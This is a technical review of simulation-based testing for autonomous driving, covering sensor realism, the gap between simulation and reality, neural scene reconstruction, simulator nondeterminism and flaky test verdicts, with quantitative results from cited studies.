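*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured how much simulated sensor data differed from real data. The lidar error was more than 60 percent lower in mixed reality, which combines real and simulated elements, than in pure software simulation. The typical operating range was only 40 to 120 cm, so this figure may not hold for a road car's lidar.

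### Radar returns

Radar measures distance, direction and relative speed with radio waves. The simplest radar model reads the positions of vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator's memory instead of simulating the waves. It removes those outside the radar's range and field of view, may add noise, and returns a list of objects.

A more detailed model casts rays into the scene and returns points. CARLA's radar does this and reports the distance, direction and relative speed of each point, but it ignores how strongly different objects reflect radio waves. The standard equation for the received power is:

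$$P_r = \frac{P_t G^2 \lambda^2 \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4}$$

$P_t$ is the transmitted power, $G$ the antenna gain, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $R$ the distance. The *radar cross-section* $\sigma$ describes how strongly the object reflects power back to the radar, expressed as an area. With rough values of 1 m² for a pedestrian and 10 m² for a car, a pedestrian at 45 m returns only as much power as a car at 80 m. A radar model without $\sigma$ makes the pedestrian too easy to detect.

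The most detailed radar models, such as PreScan's physics-based radar, calculate how the waves spread, bounce and overlap, and output the raw signal that the radar's own software would process. They can reproduce ghost objects, which appear when an echo reaches the radar by way of a guardrail. They can also reproduce how radar detects a car hidden behind another one, which happens because some waves bounce off the road underneath the nearer car. Ray casting that stops at the first surface misses both effects, but in a detailed game scene it does return points from trees and signs, which a plain list of vehicles and pedestrians leaves out.

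### Why an image that looks real can mislead a network

People recognise a pedestrian by shape and context, and hardly notice grain or slightly unnatural edges. A neural network learns whatever patterns in its training images help it give the right answer, which can include details that people ignore. A rendered pedestrian with perfectly clean edges may look convincing and still differ from everything in the training photographs. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor noise, weather and traffic behaviour among the differences that make networks perform worse when they move from simulation to the road. Simulation can also overstate a network's performance, since a clean, well-lit simulated street may be easier than a real one.

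Detectors trained on CARLA images do badly on real ones. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) tested this with roadside cameras, scoring the overlap between detected and true boxes, with 1 for a perfect match. A detector trained on 4,748 CARLA images scored 0.538. The same detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored 0.799 without training on any roadside images. After further training on 500 real roadside images, the CARLA-trained version reached 0.888.

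Making simulated images look more realistic somewhat improves how detectors trained on them perform on real images. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a video-generating model to repaint CARLA scenes. A detector trained on the repainted videos scored 40.6 out of 100 on real images, against 35.1 for one trained on the original CARLA videos. The results include no detector trained on real images, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. There is a similar gap for CARLA's simulated event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), performance on real data rose almost linearly with the share of real data in the training set.

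These experiments train on simulated images and test on real ones, whereas a simulator test usually does the reverse. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the usual simulator test. It rebuilt a 450 m residential street in Munich inside CARLA and had a network steer a simulated car along it at 20 km/h, three times with CARLA's own images and three times with images reconstructed from a real recording of the street. With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and crashed once, each time in the first quarter of the route. With the reconstructed images, it completed all three runs, as the real car had done.

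The road and the parked cars were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference in images alone turned a pass into a failure. The tests covered one street and one network, with no moving traffic. Even with the better images, the car was outside its proper driving corridor 67 percent of the time, so there was a clear difference in how it drove even though the verdicts matched.

*DriveE2E* (2025) found that a detector did worse on simulated data even when the sensor layout matched a real dataset's, mainly because the sensor data differed. Similar drops occur between two real cars with different sensors, so part of the gap has little to do with simulation. When the training and test data came from the same kind of sensor, better models still ranked above worse ones. A simulator can therefore be useful for comparing models even if their absolute scores are wrong.

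A good detection score doesn't guarantee good driving either. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave rendered images to a planner trained only on real ones. The planner's map of its surroundings changed little from one set of rendered images to another, but its driving score fell considerably more, a drop that a tester who checks only the detector could miss.

In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that simulated images don't have to look real. They trained a driving network on images of 96 by 54 pixels, with flat colours and black buildings. They then replaced the part that processes images with a network pretrained on over a billion ordinary pictures, and adapted it with 25 hours of reconstructed camera views. The resulting system drove better than other camera-based systems in two simulators. Their explanation is that such pretrained networks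 represent a car or a pedestrian in much the same way whatever its texture or lighting.

This result concerns training, where developers can adapt the network to close the gap. Someone testing a finished system must leave the network unchanged. The comparisons also took place in simulators, so they do not show how well the system would drive a real car.

### Tests that skip the sensors

Testers can avoid the image problem by using ground-truth perception. Ebadi and colleagues did this by having SVL send Apollo exact object positions and traffic light states. Their experiment used no simulated camera, lidar or radar, so readers cannot infer anything about its sensor data from SVL's "physics-based" label.

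The optimiser searching for failures could vary the time of day, the weather, and each road user's colour, path and speed. Colour and daylight could not change the positions that Apollo received, so the optimiser spent part of its search on values that probably had no effect. Rain might still have mattered if it made the simulated road slippery.

A test with ground-truth perception can reveal faults in predicting what other road users will do, planning a path and controlling the car. If the system hits a pedestrian even when it is given the pedestrian's exact position, it is unlikely to do better with less accurate information, and engineers can look for the fault outside the detector. The test can also run without rendering images, which saves computing time.

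A test with perfect input misses complete failures to detect a pedestrian as well as milder errors, such as losing the pedestrian for three frames or placing them half a metre too far left. Much of a driving system's code exists to cope with these milder errors, and perfect input hardly exercises it. A pass therefore means only that the system can handle the situation if its perception works.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that go directly from images to a driving plan. Such a network first converts the images into internal features and then plans from those features. FlowSim predicts the next features from the previous ones and a symbolic description of the scene, so it never renders an image. One step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, much faster than the image-based methods in the paper's comparison. The planning half of the network receives realistically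 imperfect input, but the run does not test the half that processes images.

### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

A newer kind of simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) groups simulators by whether they produce images from abstract graphics, from artist-made objects (as in CARLA), or by reconstructing recorded scenes. NVIDIA's open-source AlpaSim belongs to the last group, which fits neither the physics-based nor the game-engine label.

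AlpaSim's standard renderer is NuRec. As NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* explains, it converts driving logs into *3D Gaussian splat* scenes. These consist of a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along the line of sight, starting with the nearest, and adds up their colours:

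$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of light it blocks at that pixel. The product is the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. If the first blob blocks 60 percent and the second 50 percent, the first contributes 60 percent of the colour and the second 20 percent. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the drawn images match the recorded ones, so nobody has to model the buildings by hand.

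AlpaSim draws new images from the car's current position at every step, which makes the test closed-loop. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim checks for collisions and lane departures using a separate ground mesh and map, so these checks do not depend on image quality.

The same blobs can produce lidar scans. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates distances by intersecting each ray with a plane fitted to the nearby blobs, much as in ordinary ray casting. A small network trained on real scans then predicts whether each ray produces a return and how bright it is. On scans not used for the reconstruction, the median distance error was about 8 cm. The root-mean-square error was 2.85 m, so a small share of rays must have been wrong by many metres, as happens when a ray misses a pole and hits the building behind it.

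The most direct way to check such a simulator is to run the same driving software on a real recording and on its reconstruction. *DecoupleGS* (2026) did this with UniAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. The planned path was off by an average of 0.76 m on real images and 0.82 to 1.15 m on images from four neural simulators. The smallest time to collision was 3.5 seconds with real images and 2.4 to 3.3 seconds with rendered ones, so UniAD looked more dangerous in all four simulators than it did on real images. DecoupleGS came closest to the real result, but its own developers ran the comparison.

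Reconstructed scenes also seem to be better for training. *REAP* (2026) trained the perception part of a parking system in three simulators: CARLA, one built from conventional 3D meshes, and one built from Gaussian splats. It then tested each version on a real vehicle. The splat-trained version gave accurate, consistent output, while the others were noticeably worse.

NVIDIA advertises a larger benefit. In *Which open-source simulation frameworks are purpose-built for testing self-driving car policies* (2026), the company says that AlpaSim reduces the variance of important real-world measurements by up to 83 percent. The figure matches a result by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, who used an internal NVIDIA simulator that they do not name. They ran simulations of drives that had also taken place in reality, measured how closely the results agreed, and used additional simulated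 drives to correct for chance in the small real sample. With $n$ real drives, $k$ additional simulated ones and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two kinds of result, the variance of the estimated average is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\Big)$$

$F$ is the result of a real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. At intersections, the team had 138 real drives and 781 additional simulated ones, with a correlation of 0.995. The variance fell by 82.9 percent. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for an equally precise estimate.

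The saving depends on the correlation. For a four-legged robot in a different simulator, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulated runs saved practically nothing. The method also estimates averages, and a good estimate of the average distance to other cars is of little use for estimating how often the system crashes.

### When the car leaves the recorded path

A reconstruction contains only what the recording car's sensors captured. If the simulated car moves sideways, its cameras point at surfaces that the recording showed from a bad angle or not at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on UniAD's detection score, where 1 is perfect:

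| Source of the images | On the recorded path | 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.380 | not available |
| AETHER | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| HUGSIM | 0.241 | 0.197 |
| NeuroNCAP | 0.125 | 0.104 |

UniAD lost 30 percent of its score on AETHER's images when the car stayed on the recorded path, and another 9 percent when it moved 3 m to the side, so rendering itself caused the larger loss. AETHER marks each simulation step as trusted or not, depending on how far the car has strayed from the path, but it sets the limit by comparing off-path images with rendered images from the path. Images from a trusted step can therefore still be well below real camera quality.

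Image quality away from the recorded path falls faster than the detection scores suggest. *ReconDreamer#* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, on which lower is better. Its method scored 12.8 on the recorded path, 52.7 at a 2 m sideways shift and 63.8 at 3 m. Raising the camera by 1 m was as harmful as moving it 2 m sideways, which matters when testing a van with recordings from a car.

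Developers repair the damaged images with generative models, but this introduces other errors. *PRG-Fusion* (2026) reports that pure reconstruction leaves holes, generated images contain structures that were not in the recorded scene, and repaired images can have blurred lane markings or distorted vehicles. Liu and colleagues warn that a repaired image may be coherent but wrong. For a tester, an invented lane marking may be worse than a hole, because nothing in the image reveals it.

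AlpaSim deals with the problem by requiring a drive to stay within 4 m of the recorded path on either side, according to Yin and colleagues. This allows one lane change, but not a long skid or a swerve across two lanes. In the tests for *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a collision counted only if the car was within 4 m of the recorded path, so if a system swerved farther and then crashed, the crash would not have counted.

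OmniDreams replaces the reconstruction with a model that generates the video during the drive, starting from one real image, a text description and a simple map of lanes and vehicles. Its images stayed about equally realistic as the car moved away from the recorded path, while NuRec's got much worse. Across 501 scenes, four driving systems ranked in the same order with both renderers. Three of the four were the same network with four, two and one cameras, so the matching order is weaker evidence that the renderers agree than it would be with four different networks.

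Generated video becomes less like real video as a drive goes on. Over a 20-second drive, the measured difference from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Generating video also needs much more computing than reconstruction. A single high-end NVIDIA chip can generate video for one camera at 68 frames per second, but NVIDIA used 16 of these chips to reach 105 frames per second for four cameras.

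## Why the same test can give a different result when it is repeated

The same scenario, run twice with the same software on the same computer, can give different results because many driving simulators are not *deterministic*, meaning that identical inputs do not always give identical outputs. The simulated car takes a slightly different path each time, and occasionally it stops in front of a pedestrian in one run and hits them in the next. A test is *flaky* if its verdict changes between runs although nobody changed anything.

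Flaky tests make debugging harder. If a developer sees a crash, edits the code and then sees no crash, the edit may have fixed the fault, or the second run may have gone differently anyway. A deterministic simulator can still be inaccurate. If its tyre friction is wrong, for example, it can give the same wrong stopping distance every time.

### The game loop and its clock

A game engine runs in a loop. In each pass, it reads the inputs, such as a steering command, then updates the physics, and then renders an image (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021, *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*). If the physics needs shorter time steps than the images do, the engine repeats the physics update several times per image.

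The engine also has to set how much simulated time each pass covers. A game must run in real time, so many engines use a *variable time step*, which advances the simulated world by the time the last frame took to compute. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* lists this as the default mode. The time a frame takes depends on what else the computer is doing, so two runs rarely have the same sequence of steps. Simulations in this mode are not repeatable, according to CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*.

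With a *fixed time step*, each pass of the simulation loop covers the same amount of simulated time, however long the computer takes to run it. A common setting in CARLA is 0.05 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 1 m. If a pedestrian steps out just after the camera takes an image, the car travels almost 1 m before the next image can show them. With a variable step, a busy computer that needs 0.1 seconds per frame doubles that distance to almost 2 m.

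The length of the step also affects the physics. Suppose the engine first reduces the car's speed $v$ according to its deceleration $a$, and then moves the car at the new speed for a whole step $h$. The car then stops after:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{vh}{2}$$

A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² should stop in 25 m. With time steps of 0.05 seconds it stops after 24.5 m, and with steps of 0.1 seconds after 24 m. The stopping point therefore changes if the step length varies. Newer versions of CARLA reduce this error by splitting each step into up to ten physics substeps of at most 0.01 seconds, according to a later edition of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. With 0.01-second substeps, the error in this example falls to 10 cm.

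A fixed time step is not enough to make a test repeatable if the driving system runs as a separate program, as it usually does. In *asynchronous mode*, the simulator doesn't wait for the driving system. If the system needs 80 milliseconds for a decision in one run and 120 in the next, its brake command may take effect one 50-millisecond step later, after the car has travelled another metre at 20 m/s. In *synchronous mode*, the simulator waits for the system's command before each step. This makes runs more repeatable, but it gives the system unlimited time to compute each command, so the test can't reveal that the system is too slow.

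CARLA's background cars are another source of variation. CARLA (2020) introduced a deterministic mode for its Traffic Manager, the component that drives these cars. The deterministic mode needs a fixed *seed*, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, and it works only in synchronous mode.

BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode* describes a similar option, which advances the simulator's physics by a fixed amount of time per image instead of following the real clock. The company states that this does not yet make every scenario deterministic, because other sources of variation remain.

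### Other sources of variation

Modern simulators divide their work among many *threads*, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The operating system decides which thread runs when, depending on what else is running. Because computers round numbers, the order of a calculation can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a simulator adds up the forces on a car in whatever order its threads finish, the last digit of the total can change from run to run. Chance and colleagues stress that the same operations in the same order always produce the same rounding error, so rounding alone is not the problem.

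CARLA's simulated pedestrians navigate with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. If the algorithm chooses at random between equally good routes, a pedestrian may take a different path each time the test is run. Many simulators also use random numbers to set the weather, traffic and sensor noise, so testers must fix every random seed to make a test repeatable.

Results can vary if programmers use real time where they should use simulated time. Suppose a traffic light is set to change after five real seconds. If a slow computer needs ten real seconds to simulate one second of driving, the light changes after half a simulated second. If a faster computer needs only two, the light changes after two and a half simulated seconds. The driving system can therefore see a different signal at the same point in the test.

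### The same paths, a thousand times

Chance and colleagues measured how much CARLA's results vary when the same test is repeated. To keep the runs as similar as possible, they used synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and scripted the paths of all cars and pedestrians at a T-junction. They included no driving system, so any differences came from the simulator or the computer.

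They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and recorded all positions every 0.1 seconds. For each road user $a$ and moment $t$, they calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_a(t)$ of the position across the repeats, and then took the largest value:

$$\max\sigma = \max_{a,t}\,\sigma_a(t)$$

In one study using CARLA, the tolerance was 1 cm, because an error of a metre could turn a near miss into a collision. Other software ran alongside CARLA to raise the load on the processor and graphics card to as much as 95 percent.

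| Scenario | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation before any collision, at 75 percent load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |
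| Two pedestrians collide | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The 59 cm figure is a standard deviation, so the car was even farther from its average position in some runs. This variation arose after the car had hit the pedestrian, so it can affect the verdict only if the test continues after the impact. Even the second car, which had not touched anyone, began to vary between runs about five seconds after the crash.

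The two car scenarios without a collision exceeded the tolerance only when the load was above 75 percent. Running several simulations on one machine to save time can easily create such a load. Raising the simulator's priority in the operating system reduced the variation but didn't remove it. In earlier trials with the Unreal Engine, the engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

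The 75 percent limit comes from one computer and an old version of CARLA, 0.9.6, and the largest deviation measured below that limit was only just within the tolerance. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend that testers repeat the measurement on their own machines. This takes many runs, because large deviations can be rare. In one preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who makes 100 runs has a 74 percent chance of seeing no such deviation.

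### When the verdict changes

A deviation of a few centimetres need not change a verdict. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of flakiness. Suppose a tester runs scenario $i$ several times and gets the fitness values $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Its *soft flakiness* is the spread of these values:

$$SF_i = \max(f_1,\dots,f_n) - \min(f_1,\dots,f_n)$$

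The scenario is *hard flaky* if the values fall on both sides of the threshold $\theta$ that separates a pass from a fail:

$$\min(f_1,\dots,f_n) \le \theta < \max(f_1,\dots,f_n)$$

Amini and colleagues count a distance of half a metre or less from another car as a collision. If the smallest distance is 0.4 m in one run and 0.9 m in the next, the soft flakiness is 0.5 m, and the scenario is hard flaky because the system fails the first run and passes the second. If the distances are 3.1 m and 3.6 m, the soft flakiness is still 0.5 m, but the scenario is not hard flaky because the system passes both times.

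They tested five combinations of simulator and driving system. Two used the autopilots that come with CARLA and BeamNG. Two more used CARLA with outside systems: Pylot, which has separate modules for perception and control, and Transfuser, a single neural network that goes directly from sensor data to driving commands. The fifth used BeamNG's autopilot on an empty single-lane road. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each combination (100 for Transfuser, which was slow to run) and ran each scenario ten times. The table shows the share of hard-flaky scenarios for each requirement:

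| Set-up | Keep to the lane | Keep away from other cars | Keep away from fixed objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, own autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, own autopilot | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, own autopilot, empty road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

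Amini and colleagues conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG. Their data support this when each simulator runs its own autopilot, but the autopilots are different programs and may account for some of the gap. The team also fixed the types of the other vehicles in CARLA but could not do so in BeamNG. The same simulator and autopilot were almost never flaky on the empty road, so the traffic and the surroundings mattered at least as much as the simulator.

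Soft flakiness was more common than hard flakiness, but the figures are harder to interpret. The team counted a scenario as soft flaky if its spread was more than 5 percent of the largest spread in that set-up. 98 of Transfuser's 100 scenarios were soft flaky for reaching the destination, although the fitness value for this requirement varied so little that no verdict changed.

Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios in CARLA to see what differed between runs. In one, the street vanished under the car, a clear simulator fault. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example suddenly spinning around. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a car that hit a bicycle in one run and just missed it in another. Amini and colleagues argue that testers shouldn't discard such results, because they may reveal real weaknesses in the driving system.

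A single run misses many failures. With Pylot in CARLA, ten runs per scenario exposed 66 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while one run per scenario exposed 19. In search-based testing, an optimiser that runs each scenario once may discard a dangerous one because that run happened to go well, and steer the search away from it.

### Where two runs start to differ

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the moment when repeated runs diverge. They ran TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, in CARLA 0.9.15 on the 220 short routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, each of which contains one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They also tested MetaDrive, a lightweight open-source simulator, with its bundled simple driving network.

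In every time step, the driving system receives an observation $o$ from the simulator and returns an action $a$. The record of a run is therefore a sequence:

$$o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_n, a_n$$

If two runs first differ at an odd position in this sequence, the simulator sent different data. If they first differ at an even position, the driving system reacted differently to the same data. (The paper states this rule the wrong way round at one point, but its definition of the sequence and its results fit only this reading.)

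Repeated runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios. In 217 of them, they did so within the first three observations, or about the first tenth of a second. The researchers therefore identify the start-up of the scenario as the main cause. In MetaDrive, runs diverged in only 71 of 1,500 scenarios, and in 58 of these they did so within the first two observations.

The method may attribute too many differences to the simulator. It compares two actions by the angle between their vectors, which ignores the size of the actions. If the system neither steers nor brakes but presses the accelerator twice as hard in the second run, the method detects no difference until the next observation, and then attributes it to the simulator. The observations also include lidar data, and CARLA's lidar discards points at random by default. An early difference may therefore be harmless sensor noise, and does not prove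 that the cars were in different places.

Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity of two CARLA runs fell below 10 percent within 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4 percent after two minutes. They calculate this by multiplying the similarities of all observations and actions up to that moment:

$$S = \prod_{k}\frac{\cos(e_k, e'_k) + 1}{2}$$

Here $e_k$ and $e'_k$ are the entries at position $k$ in the two runs. Twelve seconds contain 480 entries, so if each pair is 99.5 percent similar, the product is only 9 percent. Two drives with a low score may still look nearly the same to a person.

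The researchers ran each scenario ten times and counted how often it violated each of about a dozen requirements. They called a scenario flaky if any of these counts changed between runs. In CARLA, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6 percent) were flaky, and 46 of those produced three or more different outcomes. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 were flaky.

Two requirements varied much more than the others in CARLA. Across the flaky scenarios, the average standard deviation was 0.47 for the number of times the car drove too slowly for the surrounding traffic and 0.32 for the number of collisions with other vehicles. It was below 0.1 for all the others, including 0.01 for collisions with pedestrians. Many of the routes are about other dangers and would give zero pedestrian collisions every time, so the low figure does not prove that pedestrian tests are reliable. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault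 in how this version of CARLA detects collisions, which may explain part of the result.

### Variation from the driving system

The driving system can cause flaky tests too, even when each of its parts is deterministic. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo in its built-in simulator, without CARLA or any other outside program. Apollo's modules run side by side and exchange messages. When the planning module starts a calculation, it uses the latest message it has received from each of the others. If a message about the car's position arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous one and may choose a different path.

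The planner always gave the same output for the same input, but the inputs changed from run to run. In one scenario, Apollo followed a waiting car safely in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it pulled up beside the car, turned left from a straight-only lane, and hit the car. Huai and colleagues collected 658 scenarios in which Apollo had crashed and ran each nine more times. Only 471 of the crashes, or 72 percent, happened again in all nine reruns.

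Neural networks can also make results vary. *VLG-Drive* (2026) tested driving networks in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives and waits for the network before each step. Some calculations on graphics chips are not exactly repeatable, and they shifted the network's first planned path by a few centimetres. This changed the car's next view of the scene, and the difference grew with each step. The score of a single drive had a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100 on the same type of chip and 16 points across different types. The average over all repeated drives moved by only 0.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. A single run was therefore unreliable for judging one scenario, but the average was still useful for judging the system overall.

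Amini and colleagues, by contrast, found no variation in the Pylot and Transfuser networks when they ran the networks alone. Whether a network gives repeatable results seems to depend on its design and the software that runs it.

### Why the published rates differ

How often a repeated test in CARLA gives a different result depends on the driving system being tested. In random scenarios drawn from the same ranges of settings, 1.2 percent of lane-keeping verdicts changed with Pylot and 40 percent with Transfuser. Amini and colleagues suspect that Pylot's conventional controller smooths out small errors, while Transfuser's single network passes them directly to the steering.

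The choice of scenarios also matters, because a difference of a centimetre changes the result only if the car was already close to failing. Bench2Drive consists of dangerous events, so many of its runs probably end close to failure, whereas many random scenarios are easy passes or certain failures. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, had earlier found 31.3 percent of 128 scenarios flaky in an older version of CARLA, and none in MetaDrive. In one of the flaky scenarios, TransFuser++ met a red car at a four-way stop. In different runs it crossed safely, got stuck, hit the red car, or hit both the car and a motorcyclist.

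How a study defines a changed result may make the biggest difference to the rate it reports. Amini and colleagues count a scenario only if it passes one requirement in some runs and fails it in others. Osikowicz and colleagues count any change in the number of violations, so a scenario is flaky if the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second, although it fails both times. In one of their flakiest scenarios, another car cut in front of TransFuser++ on a motorway. The system had a severe crash in one run and a lighter one in another, after which it drove on. A test that only checks for a collision would give both runs the same verdict. The share of tests that switched between pass and fail is therefore no higher than the 43.6 percent figure, and may be lower.

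The comparison between CARLA and MetaDrive has the same weakness. The driving systems, scenarios and requirements differed, and MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists. Osikowicz and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two simulators directly.

### Commercial simulators

Nobody seems to have published repeat-run measurements for PreScan or Pro-SiVIC like those for CARLA, BeamNG and MetaDrive. Roca and Van der Made (2019), writing for Siemens in *Validation and Verification of Automated Vehicles with OpenSCENARIO*, claim that OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for scenarios, guarantees repeatable test conditions. A file can fix where a pedestrian starts and how fast they walk, but not the order in which a computer carries out its calculations. Links to other programs can also be unreliable, and Borg and colleagues lost messages between Pro-SiVIC and Simulink.

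Some vendors advertise determinism as an advantage over game engines. Billington (2018), in *New AV simulation engine ensures deterministic results*, reports that AImotive built its own engine for its simulator aiSim2 so that the engine would render every frame the same way each time. Chance and colleagues mention a similar claim for the commercial simulator rFpro, but neither source gives measurements.

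A simulator labelled "physics-based" does not necessarily give repeatable results, because it may still use a game engine, as PreScan's physics-based camera does. According to Amini and colleagues, one team that used SVL, which is also labelled physics-based, had to avoid traffic lights to reduce flakiness. MetaDrive, the most repeatable simulator in these studies, runs on Panda3D, an open-source game engine.

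### Repeat runs and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to run each test several times. If a system fails a scenario with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

In the example above, Apollo crashed in 4 of 20 runs. If its true failure rate is 20 percent, one run has a 20 percent chance of revealing the problem and ten runs have an 89 percent chance. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes 14 runs, or 299 runs for a failure that happens once in 100 runs on average. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

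Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each as a trial before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. If a scenario gives seven different outcomes in ten runs, they advise at least 14 runs.

Researchers who compare driving systems usually average over repeated runs. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluated each model nine times in CARLA, which meant 324 drives per model on a benchmark with 36 routes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also reports how uncertain each result is. It runs each variant of a scenario with several seeds, then recalculates the result many times from random selections of those runs. This gives a range of results, which is wider when the simulator varies more.

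Repeating every test in a search takes a long time. Pylot took 5.6 minutes per run, so running 1,000 scenarios ten times each would take one computer 39 days. Amini and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings and the fitness values of a single run, whether its results would vary noticeably. The classifier's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the scenarios that vary and raises few false alarms, was 82 to 96 percent. The search then repeated only the scenarios that the classifier flagged, and a second classifier decided after each repeat whether to continue.

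With Pylot, this cut the number of runs from 10,000 to 3,631, or about 14 days. The search found worse failures than a search that ran each scenario once, though not quite as bad as those found with ten runs each. A simpler rule, running every scenario twice and continuing only if the results differed, needed 7,391 runs with Pylot. With BeamNG, the simpler rule needed slightly fewer runs than the classifiers.

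Training the classifiers also takes many simulation runs. Amini and colleagues trained them on scenarios that they had already run ten times each, and they expect a classifier to work only for the simulator and driving system it was trained on. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a team then runs many more tests with the same set-up.

Huai and colleagues built a tool that reproduces a failure without repeating the whole simulation. It records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a run, works out which ones the planner used, and replays them to the planner. This reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 crashes every time, and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78 percent. The replay tests only the planner, and the recorded inputs don't change when the planner acts differently. If a developer changes the planner, the replay can show that the faulty plan is gone,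 but not that the car would have reached its destination safely.

Testers can also run the same test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) predicts that verdicts are less flaky when both simulators agree.

Shortening a test may also help. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) remove parts of a failing test step by step and keep each shorter version that still fails in the same way. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left fewer events that could go differently. The experiments used lifts, a mobile robot and a robot arm, so the effect on driving tests is unknown. Each shorter version also has to be run several times, because one that fails only sometimes can pass in a single run.

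## What happened when the same tests were run in two simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator shows how much its results vary, but not whether another simulator would give the same verdict. Borg and colleagues compared two simulators using PeVi, an industrial function that warns drivers of pedestrians. They searched for dangerous scenarios separately in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, then ran all the scenarios from each simulator in the other. Both are labelled physics-based, so the experiment measures how far two simulators of the same kind agree.

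### Building one test in two simulators

Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues published a search-based test of PeVi in PreScan in 2016. She and others then moved the set-up to Pro-SiVIC during a two-month research visit. One co-author of the new study worked for ESI Group, which made Pro-SiVIC at the time. PeVi stayed the same, but the team had to configure Pro-SiVIC's sensors and convert the sensor data into the formats PeVi requires.

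PeVi's sensor component reports the position and speed of nearby objects and the time to collision. If an object is in the warning area or within 0.2 m of it, and the time to collision is below a threshold, PeVi passes the object's position to a camera component, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. PeVi can therefore miss a pedestrian because the camera component fails to recognise them or because the sensor component never passes on their position.

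The team kept the scene almost empty so that scenery would not affect the comparison. In PreScan, they built a straight street without buildings and switched off the pedestrian's shadow. Pro-SiVIC scenes normally start from ready-made roads, so the team took a straight stretch from a standard scene and chose similar sky and lighting.

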